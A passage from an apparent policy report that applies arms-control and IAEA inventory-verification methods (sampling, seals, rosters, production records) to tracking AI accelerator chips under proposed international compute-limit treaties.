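The United States could still use satellites to track silos, submarines and bombers. Warheads were harder to count because they sit under a missile's nose cone. In its report on 2024, the State Department judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads and might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. The warheads had no identifiers, and even a current list of missile serial numbers could not have shown whether Russia exceeded the limit unless inspectors could look under the nose cones.

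If inspections resumed, inspectors could use the old roster to look for the missiles that Russia had declared before the suspension and ask about any that were missing. But because Russia had applied the numbers itself, it could have copied an old number onto a new missile in the meantime. A protected tag, like an intact seal in Iran, would have been better evidence after such a gap. In either case, Russia would have to declare any missiles built since 2023.

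### Tanks by unit, shells by storehouse

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, limited NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact each to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The treaty did not use tags, although Fetter and Garwin had proposed them. Each country sent the others a yearly list of its units' locations and how many items each unit had. Countries also had to report when a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10% or more.

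Inspectors flew in at short notice, named a declared site after they landed, and counted the equipment there. The host had to allow this, but it could refuse a request to search an undeclared area as long as it gave reasonable assurance that the area held no equipment limited by the treaty. Once both blocs had made their reductions, the number of inspections each country had to accept per year was equal to 15% of its listed units, so each unit would be inspected about every six or seven years on average.

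This system was weak against an owner who moved tanks between sites, because inspectors could compare a unit only with its own entry. That mattered less than it would have for nuclear missiles, because a few dozen extra tanks would hardly affect a balance of 20,000 on each side, and moving thousands would probably attract attention. The treaty also had 22 signatories, all of which had to accept the same procedures. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that such agreements must satisfy a variety of countries, including those without their own satellites.

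The Defense Nuclear Agency did test tags for this treaty. In 1990 it spent about $1 million on verification research for conventional forces, including field demonstrations of tags, compared with $17 million for START.

The treaty's inspection protocol did let inspectors identify individual tanks when a country destroyed its surplus equipment. They could record the factory serial numbers of the tanks awaiting destruction, or add their own marks, and check them again when the work was finished. This made it harder for a country to substitute scrap for good tanks or to claim credit twice for the same one.

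The largest early dispute was about equipment outside the accounts. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armored vehicles east of the Ural Mountains, where the treaty did not apply. It also transferred three army divisions to its navy and claimed their equipment was exempt. The other signatories objected, and in June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to limits on the naval equipment as well. Tags could not have resolved this dispute, because the parties disagreed about which weapons would have needed them. Russia stopped taking part in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, after which the NATO members suspended it.

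The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covered far more items. Eight countries declared about 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents in 8.67 million munitions and containers. The United States kept its stockpile at nine sites and Russia at seven. For each store, a country had to declare how many munitions of each type it held, what chemical they contained and how much. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's agency, then checked the inventory.

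Under the convention's verification annex, inspectors were to use agreed seals, markers and other inventory controls. As at nuclear plants, they could seal each part of a store once they had checked it. They could also seal shipments to the destruction plant and check the seals and contents on arrival. They could then watch the weapons being destroyed. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023.

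Permanent tags would have added little here, because most of the shells sat in bunkers, where one seal could cover thousands of them, and nobody would need to recognize a particular shell after its destruction. Fetter and Garwin assumed a cost of $15,000 per tag, so 8.67 million tags would have cost about $130 billion.

Syria showed the limits of this method. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. In April 2017, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible. Accounting for the declared stock had not given inspectors control over everything Syria could use.

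### Numbers, mobility, value and secrecy

The two treaties that required serial numbers covered hundreds or a few thousand weapons, while the others that stayed in force after their destruction deadlines covered far more. This difference depends more on how much harm one extra weapon can do than on how many weapons had to be listed. A single hidden missile with ten warheads could destroy several cities, so inspectors needed to notice even small violations, while for tanks they only needed to notice large ones. The work of keeping a long list doesn't explain the difference, because tanks already have factory numbers and a few governments could easily have maintained a database of 150,000 entries.

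An item's price also affects whether a protected tag is worthwhile. A $15,000 tag would add almost nothing to the cost of a missile but would cost many times more than an artillery shell. Fetter estimated that missiles and bombers typically cost ten times as much as the warheads they carry and are much harder to hide. This helps explain why treaties counted missiles and bombers instead of warheads.

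Mobility explains START I well, which required identifying numbers on mobile missiles but not on most missiles in silos. It doesn't explain the CFE treaty, which covered highly mobile tanks without listing them individually, or New START, which numbered missiles that stayed in silos for years. The numbers had another use in New START because warheads were counted separately for each missile. It also mattered whether a treaty banned weapons or only limited them. The INF missiles were among the most mobile weapons in any of these treaties, but nobody needed to tell them apart once they were all illegal.

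Secrecy mostly affected who applied the identifier and how closely inspectors could examine it. Under both START treaties, the country that owned the missiles numbered them and chose where inspectors stood. Nuclear warheads were the most secret items, and none of the five treaties put identifiers on them.

Inspectors did attach their own tags in Iraq in the 1990s. Fetter reports that the UN Special Commission, which was dismantling Iraq's banned weapons programs, used tags to track equipment with both civilian and military uses. The UN Security Council had imposed the inspection terms after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, rather than negotiating them with Iraq as an equal.

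## How many items must inspectors check, and when does counting fail?

Inspectors can't examine everything. Under the CFE treaty, they visited about 15% of the listed units each year, and under New START, they looked under the nose cone of one missile per base inspection. A fairly small random sample can reveal a large loss. But even a complete count can be wrong if the owner moves items between visits or replaces real ones with replicas.

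### The chance of finding one false item

Suppose a list has 10 items, 2 of them are missing, and inspectors ask to see 3 at random. The chance that the first is present is 8/10. If it is, the chance for the second is 7/9, and then 6/8 for the third. Multiplying these gives a 47% chance that inspectors find all three items, and so a 53% chance that they discover the loss.

For a list of N items, of which d are missing or false, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is

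chance of discovery = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of samples of n items that inspectors could draw from N, and C(N − d, n) is the number of those samples that contain only good items. In the example, 56 of the 120 possible samples contain only good items. The formula comes from the hypergeometric distribution.

To plan an inspection, the IAEA uses a simpler approximation. Each missing item has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If the items escaped independently, all d would escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing the violation, gives

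n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The agency rounds the result up. The approximation errs slightly toward too many checks, but Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact formula never saves more than three checks in any case relevant to safeguards.

For a list of 100,000 items, the approximation gives these numbers of checks:

| Items missing or false | 20% chance of discovery | 50% | 90% | 95% |
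|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| 100 | 223 | 691 | 2,277 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 2,207 | 6,697 | 20,568 | 25,887 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 | 95,000 |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing item on a list of 100,000, inspectors need to check about 300 items if 1,000 are missing, about 3,000 if 100 are missing, and about 26,000 if 10 are missing. The share of items missing matters more than the length of the list. If 10,000 items were missing from a list of a million, 300 checks would still be enough.

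The IAEA commonly plans inspections to have a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detecting a loss. Repeated inspections raise that chance. Four inspections at 20% each have a combined 59% chance of detecting a loss that the owner never repairs.

A clean sample does not prove that nothing is missing. If 300 checks find no fault, inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1,000 of the 100,000 items are missing, but 50 could easily be missing. An early technical report, *A Formula for Determining Sample Size in Hypergeometric Sampling*, derived bounds for this kind of conclusion.

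### How small a loss matters

To use the formula, inspectors must decide how small a loss they need to detect. The IAEA expresses this loss as a number of items, d, which it calculates by dividing a significant quantity by the average amount of material in each item. Two spent fuel assemblies hold about one significant quantity of plutonium, so d is 2. In a store of 1,000 assemblies, inspectors would have to check 684 for a 90% chance of detecting that loss. If the store instead held 1,000 cans with half a kilogram of plutonium in each, d would be 16, and 135 checks would be enough.

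The thief could also take 5% from each of 320 cans. A sample of six would then have a 90% chance of including an altered can, but only a precise measurement would reveal the loss. The IAEA therefore divides its sample among several methods. Inspectors use quick tests on many items to find empty ones and make the most precise measurements on as few items as possible.

AI accelerators have no agreed equivalent of a significant quantity. In *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023) argued that small thefts matter little because the most worrying uses need thousands of chips running for weeks. They estimated that 5,000 random inspections a year would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling chips on that scale. This is plausible because, if the stock were 2 million chips, 5,000 checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of about 920 missing chips.

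*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) based the number of checks on the size of a forbidden training run. It proposed that chips keep occasional records of the models they train, so that inspectors could find evidence on any chip that had taken part. If an owner had 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 24,300 checks a year for a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, within 30 days. They would need only 771 for a run about 30 times as large, because the larger run would use many more chips.

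The paper also estimated how much work it would take to look for runs of the larger size worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks each, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Doubling the number of chips without changing the run size would double the number of inspectors needed.

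Several companies could also split a forbidden run between them. Suppose ten companies own 100,000 chips each, and each uses 100 of them for the run. Inspectors who make 300 checks at only one company have a 26% chance of finding evidence. Making 300 checks at each of the ten raises that chance to 95%.

### A complete list, a random choice and a reliable check

The formula assumes that inspectors have a complete list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, does not have one. Its license applications and export filings show how many chips exporters have shipped over time, but not which chips are at each site now. Data centers in one BIS program must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules do not require such logs.

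The lack of a list of chips and their owners may be a bigger obstacle than the number of checks. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* cites an estimate that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. If BIS had a complete list of, say, 2 million chips and their owners, and 100,000 of those chips were missing, about 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

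Inspectors must also choose the sample themselves, at random, and give the owner little time to prepare. An owner who knows that inspectors will check every fifth item on the list can avoid detection by taking only the items in between. Baker suggested that inspectors specify by identifier which chips they want to see and arrive at short notice on random dates.

Checking many items at a few sites saves travel but can greatly reduce the chance of finding missing items. Suppose an owner has 20 sites with 5,000 items each and has removed 1,000 items from one of them. A random sample of 300 items from the whole list has a 95% chance of exposing the loss, but inspectors would have to visit nearly every site. If they checked 60 items at each of five randomly chosen sites, the total would still be 300, but the chance of discovery would fall to 25% because they would probably not visit the site with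 the loss. Searches for mobile missiles have the same weakness when the owner parks the missiles together.

Grunewald estimates that about 70 site inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if inspectors visit larger sites more often. At each site, they would compare the number of servers with the records and examine a few servers closely. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

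Finally, inspectors have to recognize a false item when they check it. The IAEA distinguishes the chance of selecting a false item from the chance of identifying it as false. If a test detects half of all false items checked, inspectors need about twice as many checks, or 600 instead of 300, assuming the test's errors are independent. If every replica has a perfect copy of a genuine label, reading more labels will not help.

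For example, inspectors might read the labels on 3,000 of 100,000 chips and power up 300 of those to test them. If 100 of the 100,000 chips are replicas with perfect labels, the inspectors have a 26% chance of finding at least one. Testing all 3,000 would raise that chance to 95%. Avellar and Grunewald similarly suggest using serial numbers for screening and a cryptographic test of a working chip for confirmation. Screening saves work if the forgeries are crude, but only the confirmation tests can detect good ones.

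### Missing items and surplus items

Inspectors who work from a list can find missing items but not surplus ones, because they ask only for items that the owner has declared. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and require owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or other office within 24 to 48 hours. A company that has sold its chips to smugglers would probably fail this test eventually, but the test would never reveal 1,000 extra chips that are not on the list.

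To find surplus items, inspectors must pick objects on the site and look them up in the list. The *Executive Guide*, a manual on inventory counts based on 12 well-run sites, reports that nine of them also checked their stock this way. If 1,000 surplus chips are mixed with 100,000 listed ones, inspectors who pick about 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is not on the list.

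This works only if inspectors can pick from every place where an item might be. The manual's list includes receiving docks, shipping areas, trailers, and off-site warehouses that the company owns or rents. An inspector who sees only the server halls cannot find surplus chips in a storeroom.

A full count can also reveal a surplus, but missing items can hide it. If a site has lost 1,000 listed items and gained 1,000 unlisted ones, the total is still correct. Inspectors who also checked each item against the list would find both problems.

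Searching undeclared buildings is much less efficient. If the owner could have used any of 10,000 warehouses, inspectors who search 100 at random have a 1% chance of choosing the right one. As with undeclared nuclear sites, they need other evidence of where to look.

### Thirty, forty and fifty missiles

Counts at several sites raise a further problem, even if each count is perfect. In Fetter and Garwin's example, inspectors visit three sites in one year. Site A has 30 missiles when they come in January, site B has 40 in June, and on their December visit to site C they count 50. Suppose the treaty allows 100.

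The owner may have only 50 missiles and have moved them between sites, so that inspectors counted some two or three times. If nothing moved, the owner has 120. It could also have 300, because it might have filled site A after the January visit. The three counts prove only that the owner had at least 50 missiles in December, so they are consistent with both compliance and a large violation.

If each missile had its own tag, inspectors could tell how many different missiles they had seen. If only 100 genuine tags existed, inspectors who saw 120 different missiles would find at least 20 without a valid tag.

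### Simultaneous visits, a standstill or identifiers

One remedy is to inspect all the sites at once. The IAEA inspects groups of facilities that might lend each other material either simultaneously or within a short period, which must be shorter than the time needed to move the items. Controlled chips usually fit in a shoebox, as Schneider and colleagues noted, so even one day may be too long. For missiles, simultaneous visits would also reveal every location at once.

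At nuclear fuel factories, the IAEA may replace simultaneous visits with random visits at short notice. Suppose an owner has sold 1,000 items and can conceal the shortage at one site only by borrowing items from another. If the owner has two sites and cannot move anything after learning of a visit, inspectors who choose a site at random have a 50% chance of finding the shortage. After four visits, the chance is 94%. If the owner has 20 sites and all the missing items are from one of them, inspectors have a 5% chance on each visit and would need 59 visits to reach 95%.

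A second remedy is to stop all movement until the count is finished. According to the *Executive Guide*, every company that counted its whole warehouse at once shut down operations to do so. Another company stopped movement only for the items it was counting that day. The IAEA's accounting handbook likewise tells plants to set a time when material stops moving. Companies can trust their own staff to keep items in place, but inspectors need seals or monitored gates to confirm that the owner has stopped movement. With only one team of inspectors, a standstill across many sites could also last weeks.

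The third remedy is to identify the items, which lets them keep moving. The simplest identifier is a mark that shows someone has already counted the item. The IAEA handbook recommends colored labels, and some warehouses use numbered two-part tags, leaving one half on the item and sending the other to a control desk. These marks prevent honest mistakes, but a dishonest owner could peel off the labels and send the same items to the next site. Inspectors therefore need either marks that the owner can't remove unnoticed or a record of each item's own number.

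### A thousand items counted twice

Suppose an owner declares 50,000 items at a northern site and 50,000 at a southern one, but has secretly sold 1,000 from the south. On Monday, inspectors count 50,000 in the north. On Wednesday, the owner trucks 1,000 of them to the south, and on Friday the inspectors count 50,000 there. The inspectors have counted 100,000 items, but only 99,000 exist, because they counted the 1,000 trucked items twice.

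| Method | Work required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate counts | Count all 100,000 | Loss missed |
| Simultaneous counts | Count all 100,000 on one day, with two teams | Loss found |
| Counts with both sites closed all week | Count all 100,000, and stop transfers | Loss found |
| Numbers compared between sites, without a roster | Read about 2,700 at each site | 95% chance |
| Numbers checked against a roster | Check about 150 in the south | 95% chance |
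| The same, after the owner copies the missing numbers | Check any quantity | Loss missed |
| Identifiers authenticated | Test about 150 in the south | 95% chance |

The roster saves inspectors a lot of work. Without it, they discover the trick only if they read the same number at both sites. If they read 150 numbers at each, the chance of that is less than 1%. With the roster, they can pick 150 numbers from the southern list and ask to see those items. Since 2% of the southern items are missing, they will probably ask for at least one that the owner can't produce.

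If the owner copies the missing numbers onto the borrowed items, inspectors won't detect the loss even by reading all 50,000 numbers in the south. They would have to test whether the numbers are authentic, but a sample of 150 would again be enough if the test is reliable.

### When a count is enough

A simple equation gives the error in any series of counts:

sum of the counts − actual total on the last day = net number of items that left each site after its own count, added over all sites

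In the two-site case, a net 1,000 items left the north after Monday and none left the south after Friday, so the counts exceed the actual total by 1,000.

The error is zero if inspectors count every site at the same moment, or if all the sites stay closed until the last count, because nothing can leave between counts. If the sites stay open but inspectors can count everything that passes through the gates, as they did for new missiles at Votkinsk, they can subtract the net number that left. In all these cases, counting is enough to establish the total, as long as the objects are real and it does not matter which ones they are.

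If items move between inspections and nobody reliably counts the transfers, the error is unknown. Inspectors then need identifiers to distinguish new arrivals from items they have already counted.

The equation can't detect substitution, because it only counts objects. If an owner swaps a real chip for a replica, the count stays correct, even at a closed site if the owner made the swap before inspectors arrived. To detect the replica, inspectors need an identifier that the owner can't transfer to it, or a test that shows whether the object is real. If the owner instead swaps in a genuine but undeclared chip of the same model, a hardware test will find nothing wrong, and only an authenticated identifier can show that the chip is not the one on the list.

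## How would a facility account for AI accelerators work?

Accelerators in a large AI data center should be easier to account for than plutonium in a plant, because they are solid objects that arrive through a few doors and mostly stay where technicians install them. No international body keeps such an account yet, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted rules for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would stop companies and governments from building AI far more capable than humans, and would require each country to keep an up-to-date register of nearly all its AI chips.

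### The campus and its entries

A campus, meaning one or more data center buildings inside a fence, is the natural choice for the material balance area. The key measurement point is the loading dock, where staff record each accelerator that enters or leaves. Suppose a campus starts a quarter with 100,000 accelerators.

| Entry | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 100,000 |
| Deliveries of new chips | + 6,000 |
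| Chips received from repair | + 700 |
| Chips sent for repair | − 900 |
| Transfers to another campus | − 2,000 |
| Chips destroyed under supervision | − 300 |
| **Book inventory** | **103,500** |
| Found in racks | 101,900 |
| Found among the spares | 1,000 |
| Found broken, awaiting repair or destruction | 590 |
| **Physical inventory** | **103,490** |

Ten accelerators are missing. As at any item facility, the operator has to produce them or find the clerical mistake.

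Moving a spare into a rack doesn't change the balance, because the spare was already part of the stock. When a faulty chip goes out for repair, the manufacturer may keep it and send back a different one, so the ledger should record a shipment and a receipt. The count ends up the same, but any list of identifiers has to be updated.

Reporting working chips as scrap is the easiest way to remove them without creating a discrepancy in the records, so inspectors need to know how many failures to expect. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs about 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed one GPU, the loss would have been about 8% a year. The true loss was probably lower, since a restart clears many faults.

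At an assumed failure rate of 5% a year, a campus with 100,000 accelerators would lose 5,000 a year. Chance would typically move that figure by only about 70, so 5,500 failures would look suspicious if inspectors knew the normal rate. But the rate depends on the accelerators' model, age and cooling, so an owner could probably pass off several hundred working chips as dead if nobody examined them.

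Scher and colleagues' draft deals with this by counting a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Owners would need permission to salvage parts. They would also have to announce any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. With about 14 failures a day, the operator would have to collect broken chips and ship them in batches, or repair them on site.

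### Chip, board, server or rack

An operator could keep the ledger short by entering each rack as one item. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, so about 1,400 entries would cover 100,000 GPUs. But technicians can slide a tray of GPUs out while the rest of the rack keeps running, and the ledger would still show one rack.

Using the server as the unit has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Many servers hold eight GPUs, and someone can take one out. Millstone lost track of its two fuel rods in the same way. Boards are harder to split, but some carry more than one accelerator, and a workshop with the right equipment can remove a chip from one board and solder it to another.

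The chip package, which contains the processor and its memory, is the smallest unit that still works as an accelerator. Nobody can divide it between two sites and keep both halves working, so it is the safest unit of account. But a heat sink usually covers it, so an inspector can't read a number on the package without taking the server apart.

A practical ledger would therefore have an entry for each package and record which board, server and rack holds it. When a technician moves a package, the facility would update its entry with the new location. Inspectors could count racks and servers on most visits and open a sample of the servers to check the packages inside.

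Packages also differ greatly in computing capacity, so a ledger needs a second total to track it. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a GPU that was widely used in 2023 and 2024. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organization Epoch AI, one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs equals about 2.3 H100s, while a TPU v5e, an older and smaller model, equals about 0.2. If an owner replaced ten of the new TPUs with ten of the old ones, the number of packages would stay the same, but the campus would lose about 21 H100-equivalents.

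### Production records as the opening entry

When US inspectors began monitoring the Votkinsk missile plant, they could not count the missiles that had already left. A chip ledger would likewise lack an independent count of chips already shipped if it relied on owners to declare their first inventory. Production records offer a way to check those declarations, because every advanced accelerator passes through one of a few factories.

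*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how concentrated the AI chip industry is. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at these companies' plants and follow each new chip until its owner installs it at a declared site.

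A chip factory resembles a bulk-handling facility in that counting items is not enough to account for its product. Each silicon wafer it processes holds many copies of a chip, some of which don't work. Suppose a factory ships 10,000 wafers with 60 processors on each, and inspectors know only that between 75% and 85% of the processors work. Even with an exact wafer count, the number of working processors could be anywhere from 450,000 to 510,000.

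Unlike plutonium stuck in a glovebox, each processor gets its own test. An inspector can use the test records to count the working processors, and from then on the account tracks individual items. The remaining weak point is that a factory could record working processors as failures and sell them, so inspectors would have to retest a sample of the rejects or watch their destruction.

Inspectors can also check records from different suppliers against each other, as the IAEA does when it matches shipments with receipts. Suppose an accelerator needs two processors and eight stacks of memory. A packaging plant that secretly made 20,000 extra accelerators would need 40,000 processors and 160,000 memory stacks, and would have to explain where they went. To hide the extra production, it would need its suppliers' help or would have to falsify its own scrap records.

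Epoch AI, an outside group, has attempted a rough version of this reconciliation. Each quarter, it estimates the number of processor wafers and packaging wafers, and the dollar value of memory, used in chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It subtracts these from world supply and labels the remainder "Other". This remainder combines purchases by other chip designers, unused capacity, suppliers' stocks and estimation errors, much as MUF combines losses with measurement error.

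In the last quarter of 2024, the residual category, "Other", rose to about 38% of the memory supply. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new US export controls. The residual was useful as a warning, but it could not show who had the memory.

Timing causes further errors. Epoch AI assumes that a processor uses factory capacity 12 weeks before its sale and that packaging and memory follow about a month later. These assumptions matter because output is growing fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them, 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. An accountant who used one quarter's figure for the other would be wrong by more than 300,000 chips. Inspectors with access to the factories could avoid such errors by following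 each batch.

### How many accelerators can the public trace?

No public ledger of accelerators exists, but Epoch AI's estimates show how much an outsider can learn about them. In Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of an earlier version, 20.2 million AI chips had been produced, 15.7 million were traced to an owner, and 15% were found at a known site. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, about 1.1 million went to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

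The 20.2 million are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI uses that unit for its totals. The 15% is older than the other figures. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* and is the share at 13 US sites, which had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The same sites would have only 12% of 20.2 million.

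The public can now locate more of the world's AI chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that by July 2026 Epoch AI was tracking over 60 sites with about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. These figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents. Some of the sites were still under construction, so the share of working chips that the public can locate may be below 27%.

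An accelerator's owner is easier to identify than the building that houses it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The country is often known too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

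Most of these numbers come from financial reports. Epoch AI infers Nvidia's shipments from its revenue and prices, while the Chinese company Cambricon stated in its 2025 annual report how many units it had made and sold. In most of the resulting 90% ranges, the upper end is about twice the lower end. For example, Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates shipments of the TPU v5e in early 2024 at 416,000, with a range from 307,000 to 548,000.

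The estimates also leave out events that a real ledger would have to record. Epoch AI counts a chip when the supplier delivers it, but that delivery may be to a company that assembles servers, and the chip may take weeks or months more to enter use in a data center. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners later retire, and the Chinese total in its *AI Chip Owners* excludes smuggled chips. In nuclear terms, the world has an approximate book inventory of accelerators but no physical inventory to compare it with.

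### What a power meter can show

Accelerators use a great deal of electricity, so inspectors might try to measure the stock in bulk by reading a power meter. If each chip accounts for about 1 kW, a campus drawing 100 MW should contain about 100,000 chips. A 1% error is 1 MW, enough to hide 1,000 chips. If 1% is the standard deviation, the formula for plutonium plants applies, and inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 3,300 chips or more.

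The 1 kW figure is approximate. Epoch AI notes that a data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. By that rule, a 1% error on a 100 MW campus could hide the following numbers of chips.

| Accelerator | Rated power | Site power per chip | Chips hidden | H100-equivalents hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 225 W | 450 W | 2,200 | 440 |
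| TPU v6e | 380 W | 760 W | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| H100 | 700 W | 1,400 W | 710 | 710 |

The facility's load varies by much more than the meter's error. Meters that utilities use to bill large customers commonly have a rated accuracy of 0.2% or 0.5%, which corresponds to 200 or 500 chips at 1 kW each. A chip's rated power is roughly the most it can draw continuously, and it draws far less while waiting for work. If average use fell from 80% of rated power to 79%, the chips' total power draw would fall as much as if 1.25% of them, or 1,250, had been removed. Cooling also needs more power on hot days, and thousands of chips in one training run may start and pause together.

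An owner could easily deceive the inspectors by removing 1,000 chips and running the others a little harder, or by installing electric heaters that draw the same power. A separate meter for each rack would help find honest mistakes, because one chip in a rack of 72 is 1.4% of the load, but it would not stop someone from replacing a chip with a heater.

Power readings are better for exposing large contradictions than for establishing the number of accelerators, which inspectors can do more simply and accurately by counting. If a campus declares 20,000 H100s but draws 100 MW, inspectors should ask what else is inside.

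### Looking for a significant quantity

For accelerators, the nearest equivalent of a significant quantity is the number needed to carry out a forbidden training run before anyone noticed they were missing.

That number depends on the size of the run and the time available. Treaty proposals usually measure a run by its total arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at a realistic but optimistic speed, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, their limit for any training run. At that speed, about 130 H100s could do it in 90 days and about 390 in 30 days.

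Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in four proposals from 2025: Scher and colleagues' draft, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The numbers of H100s in the table follow from Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed.

| Proposal | Largest training run allowed (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Cluster size at which monitoring or licensing begins |
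|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 130 | More than 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 1,300 | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 130,000 | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 130,000 | About 1,000 H100s |

The largest training run allowed varies by a factor of 1,000 across the proposals, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A rough count of chips would be enough at the highest limit, because a thief would have to take more chips than most campuses hold to exceed it. At the lowest, the loss of two of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks could matter.

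The time between reports also matters. Scher and colleagues propose that countries update their registers every 90 days. If countries reported only once a year, 32 missing H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations between reports. The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on the same reasoning.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-GPU servers in one building would exceed the threshold, as would a group of 32 TPU v6e chips. The draft also counts chips in separate places if fast links connect them or they work together, so an owner could not legally avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two rooms.

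Any such number would need regular revision. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little, but better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues expect the threshold might have to fall to 8 H100s. A lower threshold would require more careful counting at a declared campus and may make hidden sites too hard to detect.

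Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that existing methods would find most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. In a test they cite, software that looks for data centers in satellite images recognized every site above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container and has ordinary air conditioning. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if its owner actively concealed it. Production records might show that the hidden chips exist, but not where they are.

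### Seals, cameras and the American rule

The simplest way to keep a campus account accurate between visits is for inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. This needs no new technology, and they consider it ready for immediate use, provided the owner grants access.

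Seals are less convenient. A rack of 72 accelerators with a failure rate of 5% a year would need a repair about every 100 days. On a campus of 100,000 accelerators, technicians would break about 5,000 seals a year. Electronic seals that log each opening would help. The operator could also leave failed chips in place and repair them together during one week each quarter, with inspectors present.

Cameras and guards at the exits would interfere less with daily work. But accelerators are much smaller than missiles, so a data center would have to screen people and bags at every door as well as trucks at the dock. As at nuclear plants, inspectors would also need the building plans to know that they had found every door.

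In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest enclosures that would reveal or resist any attempt to open a server, though they say that designing and manufacturing suitable ones still needs work. An enclosure could protect monitoring devices as well as chips, but repairs would remain a problem.

The United States already requires inventory records from some data centers abroad. The BIS program that Avellar and Grunewald describe covers Data Center Validated End Users, companies that can receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. These companies must keep inventory logs and submit reports every six months. Their records contain much of what a campus ledger needs.

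The program also has limits as a model. It covers foreign data centers, but most of the world's accelerators are in the United States. Its six-month interval is twice the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, and long enough for about 64 missing H100s to perform 10²⁴ operations. A log that the owner writes is only a declaration until someone checks it.

For such checks, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the company send inspectors its serial numbers, a map of its racks, and its shipping and receiving logs before the visit. On site, inspectors would compare a random sample with these records, test whether the machines work, and check the labels for signs of tampering. The company would also have to name its representatives in advance. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm during an inspection.

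### Which IAEA tools carry over?

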